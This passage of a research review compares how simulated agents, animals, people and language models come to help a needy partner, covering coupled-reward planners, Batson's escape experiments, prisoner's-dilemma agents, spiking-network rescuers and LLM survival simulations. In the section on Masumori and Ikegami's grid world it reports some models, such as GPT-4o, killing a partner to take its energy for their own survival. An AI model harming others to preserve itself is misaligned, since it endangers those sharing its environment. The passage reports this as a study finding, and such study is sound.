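The second part is a partner-welfare term with U_partner = −d_other and b = 0.4λ. Calculating it earlier in the program does not change the arithmetic.

However, this term has little influence on the choice. Sanyal breaks the one-step decision into the contributions below, where positive numbers favour PASS and negative ones favour EAT.

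| Part of the score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.500 | −0.100 |
| Arousal | +0.150 | +0.208 |
| Salience | 0 | 0 |
| Body-budget error | −0.050 | −0.031 |
| Total | −0.400 | +0.077 |

Coupling shifts the total by 0.477, of which 0.400 comes through valence and only 0.019 through the body-budget error. Valence also depends on coupled distress, so it could amount to a second bonus if it varied linearly with the Partner's distress. The total does not change linearly with λ, which suggests that the Partner's need counts for more in some internal states than in others, unlike with a fixed-weight bonus.

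The breakdown also complicates the idea that the Possessor passes food to reduce its coupled distress. At λ = 0.95, valence and body-budget error both still favour eating, and the planner predicts a body-budget error about 0.08 higher after passing than after eating. The Possessor passes because arousal outweighs both. Arousal favoured passing even without coupling, so it cannot be the reason the switching point is as high as 0.91.

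Sanyal's stronger argument concerns the Possessor's estimate of its own energy, which the Partner's distress also alters. Leaving out the limits that keep each value between 0 and 1, the planner updates this estimate in two stages:

E_pred = E_model − k_h(d_self + λ·d_other)
new E_model = E_model + k_pe(E_true − E_pred)

E_model is the current estimate, E_true is the actual energy after the step, and k_h and k_pe are constants. A bonus added to the score would change none of this, so Sanyal is right that the coupling has an effect that a bonus lacks.

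Surprisingly, if both constants are positive, the Partner's hunger makes the Possessor underestimate its own. A hungry Partner lowers the energy the Possessor predicts for itself. The true energy is then higher than predicted, so the Possessor raises its estimate. Substituting one equation into the other shows that the Partner adds k_pe·k_h·λ·d_other to the estimate at each update. With a k_h of 0.1, a λ of 0.95 and a Partner 0.5 short of its setpoint, the estimate would settle between 0.04 and 0.05 higher than without the Partner's contribution.

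The lesion results are consistent with both coupling and a bonus for the partner's welfare. Sanyal cites them as evidence that coupling is not just a relabelled bonus, because cutting the coupling stops the helping and leaves the rest of the planner intact. But deleting a bonus would have the same effects, and computing the bonus from an incorrect partner signal would also disrupt helping.

A better experiment would compare the coupled planner with one that has an explicit bonus instead of coupling, tuned so that both pass the meal in the standard task. The experimenter would then put the Partner out of reach. The bonus planner should behave as if the Partner were absent, since its bonus would be the same for every available action. In the coupled planner, the Partner's hunger would still affect valence, arousal and the energy estimate, and might change how the Possessor eats or avoids the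 hazard. The equations suggest that the coupled planner would predict less benefit from food once its true energy came close to the setpoint. If the two planners made the same choices throughout, the difference between coupling and a bonus would not affect behaviour in these tasks.

### Relieving distress and caring about the other

Psychologists have a related dispute about whether people who help someone in pain want to end that person's suffering or their own unpleasant feeling of witnessing it. The psychologist Daniel Batson uses "empathy" for feelings directed at the other person, such as sympathy and compassion, and "personal distress" for feelings such as alarm and upset. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, most philosophers who write about altruism count help as altruistic only if it comes from an ultimate desire for the other's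 well-being, which is a desire the helper does not have merely as a means to something else.

The fact that someone helps doesn't show whether they ultimately want relief from their own distress or an end to the other person's suffering. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article by psychologists who worked on these experiments, compares the problem to one equation with two unknowns. They changed the situation so that helping was no longer the best way to reach one of the two goals. An easy exit should make a person less likely to help if they mainly want relief, but leaving would not satisfy a desire to end the other person's suffering.

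*Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), by Batson and colleagues, reports two experiments. In one, 44 female students watched another student, "Elaine", appear to receive electric shocks. They believed they were seeing her on closed-circuit television, but she was an actor on a recording. Elaine seemed to find the shocks very uncomfortable, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Students in the easy-escape condition could leave if they refused, while the others would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the researchers showed each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to her own or very different.

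| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy, on either account | less help | more help |
| High empathy, if the student wants relief | less help | more help |
| High empathy, if the student wants Elaine's suffering to end | more help | more help |

The results matched the prediction for students who want Elaine's suffering to end. In-Mind reports that in more than half a dozen experiments of this kind, people with low empathy consistently helped less when escape was easy. People with high empathy generally helped either way. But when Batson's team told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those with high empathy helped less if they could leave, perhaps because the wish to avoid pain outweighed their concern.

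Critics objected that walking out of a room does not stop a person from thinking about the victim. A student who expected to go on feeling bad would have a selfish reason to help even when free to leave. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by also varying how easily people expected to stop thinking about the victim. People with high empathy still helped when they expected to stop easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the study as a major advance but does not accept that it proves human altruism, since helpers might, for example, fear divine punishment or want to follow a social norm.

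Another objection is that empathy blurs the boundary between self and other, so that helping someone becomes a way of looking after oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the usual tests measure how similar or close people feel, and do not show that anyone takes another person to be themselves. In Yoshida and Man's agents, self and other do merge in the reward, which is a single number for both. At a weight of 0.5, a fall of 2 in the Partner's drive earns exactly as much as a fall of 1 in the Possessor's own. The bodies remain separate, though, and a Possessor in the full condition receives separate readings of the two energies.

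The simulations have no equivalent of easy escape, because under coupling the Possessor can lower the Partner's term only by feeding the Partner. In Yoshida and Man's environments, the Possessor has lost reward for the whole rise in the Partner's drive by the time an episode ends, and it gets none of that reward back. In Sanyal's corridor, the Partner's death does not end the episode.

Lesion experiments, which switch off the coupling in a simulated agent, do not show the agent's motive for helping. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports a similar intervention on animals. Rats given an anti-anxiety drug did not free a trapped cagemate, although they did open a container to reach chocolate. The paper concludes that rats need to be capable of an emotional response to help. But a rat that wants relief from its own distress and a rat that is concerned for its cagemate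 would both stop helping if the drug removed that response, so the result does not show which motive the rats had.

### A corridor with a screen

A researcher could add an escape to Yoshida and Man's corridor by installing a screen that the Possessor can close between itself and the Partner. The decoder version would suit this best, since the Possessor's reward there already depends on the Partner's visible expression. One action would close the screen permanently in the easy-escape condition, while in the difficult one the Possessor would have to hold it shut at every step and so could not eat.

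The Partner should start the episode hungry, because a Possessor that feeds its Partner regularly keeps the Partner's drive close to zero, and closing the screen would then earn it almost no reward. With the Partner at −0.6, closing the screen could earn a reward of 18 in one step. The Possessor would need at least six deliveries to earn as much from the Partner's recovery.

The outcome would depend on what the Possessor's drive contains while the screen is closed.

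| Partner's term while the screen is closed | Expected behaviour when escape is easy |
|---|---|
| zero | the Possessor closes the screen and lets the Partner starve |
| the Possessor's running estimate of the Partner's energy | the Possessor keeps delivering, if the estimate keeps falling |
| the Partner's true drive | the Possessor keeps delivering |

If the reward counts a hidden Partner's drive as zero, or still counts its true drive, the designer has already decided the result, as in the observation-only condition. It is more interesting if the reward uses a running estimate of the drive. A Possessor that trained its estimate only for accuracy, as Yoshida and Man's Possessors train their decoders, would continue to register the Partner's growing hunger, like a student who expects to keep thinking about Elaine. It would then help despite the screen, but it could still be helping to relieve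 its own signal. To test that, the researcher would also have to give the Possessor a way to erase the estimate, as Stocks and colleagues did in effect when they made the victim easy to forget.

The essay *Social drives 1* describes the same problem in people. It proposes that the human brain produces an unpleasant signal when a friend seems to be suffering, which encourages people to look away as well as to help. To explain why people keep paying attention to a suffering friend, the essay suggests that they enjoy the thought of being admired for their compassion, and that anxiety can hold their attention against their will. It also argues that the signal has to respond to beliefs as well as sights, because otherwise a person who saw a large spider could feel better by closing their eyes.

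### What empathy and altruism can mean here

Some definitions of altruism ignore motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that requires only a benefit to the recipient, and every coupled agent that feeds a hungry Partner meets it. A stricter one, behavioural altruism, also requires that the helper lose something by helping, with no foreseeable compensation. Helping in Yoshida and Man's corridor does not meet this definition, since the Possessor can make deliveries there without losing anything. In Sanyal's corridor, the Possessor ends with 0.14 less energy than if it had not helped, so its helping meets the definition if only energy counts, but not if a better score counts as compensation.

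The philosophers' definition is harder to apply. The coupled reward has a separate term for the Partner's drive, so lowering that drive earns reward even if the Possessor's own energy never benefits. If the reward formula describes what the agent ultimately wants, the Possessor wants its Partner fed for the Partner's sake. But the same formula also fits an agent that ultimately wants reward and feeds its Partner only to get it. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, would call even an ultimate desire for another's welfare "non-classical" altruism if reward learning had produced it. Both definitions assume an agent with desires, and none of the experiments provides evidence that these small networks have any.

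Yoshida and Man describe the motive for helping in two ways. They open by observing that people who see suffering feel personal distress and are driven to help, the motive that Batson contrasts with empathy. Later they conclude that prosocial behaviour requires "an internalized motivation for the well-being of others", which sounds more like concern. Their experiments fit either description. They also write that their agents learn to feel as their partners feel, but the experiments don't measure feeling.

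Sanyal disclaims any finding about empathy, altruism or consciousness, and recalls how observers are tempted to describe Valentino Braitenberg's "vehicles", very simple imagined machines, in psychological terms. The paper's own terms "distress" and "rescue" carry some of the same risk, since they refer only to energy levels. "Prosocial behaviour", which both papers use, is easier to defend because it can describe an action that benefits another agent without specifying why the agent performed it.

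## The same contrast in agents built on other principles

The reward in the food-sharing experiments gave an observation-only agent no reason to help, so its failure to help was certain in advance. Other researchers' agents, built on different principles, could better test whether knowing about a partner's need leads to helping. Agents that play a repeated game reproduce the observation-only result, but for much the same mathematical reason. A brain-inspired agent and a simulation of living cells show similar patterns, though their designs reveal less about observation. Language models are the most open test, because the designers of a simulation do not set how much a model cares about its partner. Most of the models did not help, but one usually did.

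### Predicting a partner in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) built agents on active inference, a theory from neuroscience. Such an agent chooses the action with the lowest expected free energy, G. An action has a low G if it is expected to bring outcomes the agent prefers or information it lacks. In these experiments, the preference term of G is the negative of the expected payoff. The agents have no bodies to regulate, so the partner's payoff takes the place of its bodily need.

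Two agents play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, choosing at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent compares its two options using

G_social = (1 − λ)·G_self + λ·G_other

where G_self reflects the agent's own expected payoff and G_other its partner's. Unlike Sanyal's λ, this one is a share of the total. At 0 the agent counts only its own payoff, and at 1 only its partner's. A given λ is equivalent to a coupling weight w of λ/(1 − λ), so Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of one third.

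All the agents also predict each other's moves with a simple built-in predictor. Some can also learn about their opponent. They keep many competing guesses about how cooperative, reciprocal, consistent and concerned it is, and give more weight to the guesses that fit its moves. Albarracin and colleagues compared pairs of identical agents over 25 random seeds.

| Agents | λ | Learn about the opponent | Mutual cooperation | Mutual defection |
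|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0 | no | 0% of rounds | 100% |
| Prediction only | 0 | yes | 0% | 96% |
| Concerned | 0.6 | yes | 95% | 0% |

The prediction-only agents are the observation-only control, and they did not cooperate. The payoffs explain why. Let q be the probability that the partner cooperates. By a formula that Albarracin and colleagues use in their opponent model, cooperating instead of defecting changes an agent's blended payoff by

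5λ − 1 − q

At λ = 0 this is negative for every q, so an agent that considers only the current round, as these did, should defect however well it predicts its partner. As in the food-sharing environment, the experiment confirms that the program works, but its result was almost certain in advance.

An agent with some concern for its partner should cooperate when λ is above (1 + q)/5, which is 0.2 if the partner is sure to defect and 0.4 if it is sure to cooperate. The threshold is higher with a cooperator because the agent loses 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains 3, while with a defector the agent loses 1 and the partner gains 4. As in Sanyal's tasks, the threshold depends on how the helper's loss compares with the partner's gain. When both agents had the same λ and learned about each other, they cooperated in 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7. The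 rise is gradual because the agents choose with some randomness.

The formula may also explain an inconsistency in the results. For an agent with a λ of 0.2 and a partner with 0.7, the rate of mutual cooperation is 49% in one analysis and 1.8% in another. With the amount of randomness that Albarracin and colleagues use elsewhere, the formula gives a cooperation rate of 50% for an agent that expects its partner to defect and 1.8% for one that expects its partner to cooperate. Beliefs about a partner can therefore strongly affect whether an agent that already has some concern for it cooperates.

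Concern also exposed agents to exploitation. When an agent with λ = 0.6 met one with λ = 0, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it earned 4.99 points less per round than its partner, where the largest possible gap was 5. It also cooperated with a program that always defects, even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly. At this λ, cooperating improves the blended payoff by at least 1 point whatever the agent expects its partner to do, so predicting defection doesn't protect it.

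The result at λ = 0 depends on the agents looking only one round ahead. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's previous move, and is about to cooperate. A purely self-interested agent that looks two rounds ahead can earn 8 points by cooperating and then defecting, but only 6 by defecting twice. If it replans each round, it will keep cooperating. Accurate prediction would then produce cooperation without any concern for the partner. Albarracin and colleagues tested planning against tit-for-tat at λ = 0.3, where looking two rounds ahead instead of one raised cooperation from 47% to 95%. They acknowledge that patient self-interest may produce some of the cooperation that λ produces in their model.

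### Feeling a partner's distress

*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) models emotional contagion with a spiking neural network, whose units send each other brief pulses as neurons do. Agent A first explores a grid alone. When it runs into danger, its negative-emotion neurons fire and its colour turns from green to red. The network strengthens connections between neurons that fire at nearly the same time, so A learns to associate red with its own negative emotion. Later, when A sees agent B turn red, A's negative-emotion neurons fire.

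These neurons suppress simulated dopamine neurons, which supply part of A's reward. A therefore earns reward when its negative emotion stops, which happens only when B is safe. B's distress thus acts on the same neurons as A's own distress. This mechanism is closer to the psychological meaning of affective empathy than Yoshida and Man's added drive term, although B's distress does A no physical harm.

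In the rescue task, A earns 10 points for reaching its own goal and loses 1 for every step. A can rescue B by going to a different square, but this usually means a detour. Zhao and colleagues varied what they call the empathy level by adding connections that inhibit the negative-emotion neurons, and measured it by how often those neurons still fired.

| Empathy level | Rescues per 10 episodes after training |
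|---|---|
| 95% | 10 |
| 70% | 5 to 9 |
| 45% | 3 to 6 |
| 20% or less | 0 |

At levels of 80% and above, A rescued B almost regardless of distance. At intermediate levels, A helped mainly when the rescue square was close. Rescues began once relief was worth about 9 points to A, judging from the published ratio of relief to total reward. The researchers deliberately gave relief enough weight to take priority over A's own goal, so the reliable rescues at high levels reflect that choice. The effect of distance is more informative, since it shows that A weighed the effort of helping against the relief.

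The experiment has no observation-only control, which would keep the information about B's distress but remove the reward for relieving it. The firing of the negative-emotion neurons both signals B's distress to A and determines A's reward, so inhibiting them removes the information and the motive together. The agent that never helped therefore corresponds to the uncoupled baseline. An agent in an observation-only control would have no reason to make the detour, because B's distress would affect neither its steps nor its goal.

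Zhao and colleagues also compared their agent with others in a game where three agents can clear ten snowdrifts. Each time an agent clears a drift, all three gain 6 points and the one that cleared it loses 4.

| Agents | Average number of drifts cleared |
|---|---|
| Spiking network, full empathy | 8.5 |
| Learners that maximize the average reward | 6.7 |
| Learners averse to inequality | 6.2 |
| Empathic deep Q-learning | 4.6 |
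| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 4.3 |
| Spiking network, zero empathy | 0.3 |

The researchers classify empathic deep Q-learning as cognitive empathy, but it also gives weight to the other agent's estimated reward, so it is not an observation-only control.

The bottom row is also hard to explain by selfishness. Clearing a drift brings an agent a net gain of 2 points, so a selfish agent should do it when nobody else will. Ordinary learners without any social term cleared about four drifts. The empathy setting must therefore have changed more than concern for others. The added inhibition may also suppress the neurons for the agent's own negative emotion, which the drifts provoke in every agent at the start.

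More information did improve the rescuer's choices in a test with a deceptive partner. B pretended to be in distress half the time. Over ten trials, A made 124 useful rescues and 63 pointless ones, and it reached its own goal in only four. Zhao and colleagues then had A check whether B's surroundings resembled those in which A itself had felt distress. The pointless rescues stopped, and A reached its goal every time. As in the food-sharing environment, the agent already had a motive to help, and knowing more about its partner made its help more efficient.

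### Cells that share stress

In *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* (Shreesha and Levin, 2024), simulated cells on a grid have to rearrange themselves into a picture of a smiling face. A cell is in need, or stressed, when it is in the wrong place. A cell already in place detects stressed neighbours and sends out a signal that draws other misplaced cells towards them, but it blocks any cell that tries to move through it. With stress sharing, a blocked cell passes its stress to the cell in its way, which then opens a temporary channel.

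Shreesha and Levin evolved populations of these grids for 1,000 generations. On a 30 × 30 grid, populations with stress sharing completed the face by about generation 400. Populations without it reached a fitness of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.975 for populations whose cells could not move.

Cells without stress sharing resemble observation-only agents, since they detect a neighbour's stress and still do not make way. But the researchers programmed shared stress to open a channel, so a cell does not choose or learn to yield. It also loses nothing by yielding, because it keeps its place. The simulation therefore shows how much a group gains when its members make way for each other, but doesn't test whether sharing stress would motivate them to do so.

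### Language models that need energy

Language models learn from text in which people often help others in need, and developers then train the models to be helpful. They might therefore help a partner even when the simulation doesn't reward them for it.

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, put five small language models, with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, into a simulation where they use energy for every token (a word or part of a word) they generate. Larger models use more energy per token. A model gains energy by answering multiple-choice questions. At zero energy it shuts down, and only a donation from another agent can restart it. Each agent can see the others' energy levels and whether they have shut down.

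Hansen and colleagues ran every experiment with each of two instructions. They told competitive agents to maximize their own energy and cooperative agents to maximize the group's total energy. The competitive agents thus had information about their partners' need but no incentive to relieve it.

| Setting | Most generous agent's donations, competitive | Most generous agent's donations, cooperative |
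|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0% of its actions | 29% |
| No discussion between agents | 1% | 13% |
| No memory of earlier rounds | 1% | 16% |
| Half as many questions | 0% | 24% |
| Same price per token for all models | 0% | 0% |

In the main experiment, competitive agents made about 550 decisions over five runs and never donated, even though the two largest models shut down in every run. Cooperative agents made 59 donations to those two models. Some donors gave so much that they also shut down. The most generous agent ran out of energy in two of its five cooperative runs and in no competitive runs. When all models paid the same price per token, none shut down and none donated under either the cooperative or the competitive instruction, so donations depended on severe need as well as on the shared goal.

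The cooperative donations may not have served that goal. The two largest models earned back less than half of the energy they spent, so restarting them tended to reduce the group's total. The donors may have misjudged this or responded more to a partner's shutdown than to the total.

The competitive result looks like the observation-only result, but it is harder to interpret because the agents were told to maximize their own energy. A model inclined to help might not donate simply because it is following that instruction, and the experiment has no neutral condition that would reveal such an inclination.

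*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) came closer to a neutral condition by telling agents only to survive for 13 turns. Each simulation had four copies of one model. The copies lost one unit of power per turn, could see each other's state, and could transfer power if they met at a table. Across 11 models, the average number of transfers was effectively zero. But the agents seldom needed transfers, because they started with enough power to survive in two of the three resource settings, and in the scarcest one all four could survive by drawing equally on a shared battery.

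Mohammadi and Yavari then gave the agents internal variables for guilt and satisfaction. When a variable was high enough, the program described it to the agent in words. Cooperative behaviour increased by over 1,000%, though from almost nothing. Satisfaction rose when an agent transferred power, whether or not the recipient needed it. The change therefore rewarded giving and did not couple the agent to its partner's need.

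### Sharing without an instruction to share

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave their agents no goal. The prompt described the rules of a grid world, including that an agent dies when its energy runs out and that it can share energy with others or kill them to take theirs. In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each, on a grid with no food. Staying still used 1 unit per step and moving used 2.

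| Model | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave away energy it needed to stay alive, without a shared goal or any instruction to value its partner's survival. This is the clearest exception to the pattern in the other studies. The percentages and their spread match six trials per model, so Haiku shared in five of six. With so few trials, its true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%, and a model that never shared in its six trials could still have a true rate as high as 46%.

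When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, and GPT-4o mini went from never sharing to sharing in half its trials. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) notes a similar sensitivity to prompts in studies where models divide money. Masumori and Ikegami's agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

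Haiku's sharing does not show that it was responding to its partner's need. The prompt listed the positions of nearby agents but not their energy, so an agent could learn that its partner was starving only from messages or by inference. The trials also included no well-fed partner for comparison. GPT-4o shared often in a larger simulation with plenty of food, but in the starvation trials it never shared under the original prompt and shared in only 17% of trials under the game prompt. This suggests that its own surplus mattered more than its partner's hunger.

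### How far the observation-only result generalizes

The proof that observation alone cannot produce helping applies to the food-sharing Possessor, and a self-interested player who looks one round ahead is in a similar position. The proof does not cover language models, because they enter a simulation with tendencies from earlier training, while a Possessor's only motive is the reward its designers wrote. Haiku may therefore be less like an observation-only agent that helped than like an agent in the full condition whose coupling weight nobody chose or measured. Its behaviour shows that agents can help when a simulation gives them no incentive to, but helping may still require some motive in addition to knowledge of the partner's state.

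Another experiment separates motive from information more directly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models play a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give another player, who has no say. Inducing sadness in reasoning models made them give more, even though they had learned nothing new about the recipient. The effect was weaker and less consistent in other models. The sadness was unrelated to the recipient's situation, so it was not a form of coupling.

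To test whether language models help in response to need, an experiment should state each partner's energy, give no goal that favours either agent, and vary only the partner's hunger. If the model shared more when its partner was hungrier, it would be responding to need and not just giving out of habit. Varying the model's own energy as well would show how much of it the model will give up to relieve a given amount of its partner's hunger, which would amount to measuring its coupling weight.
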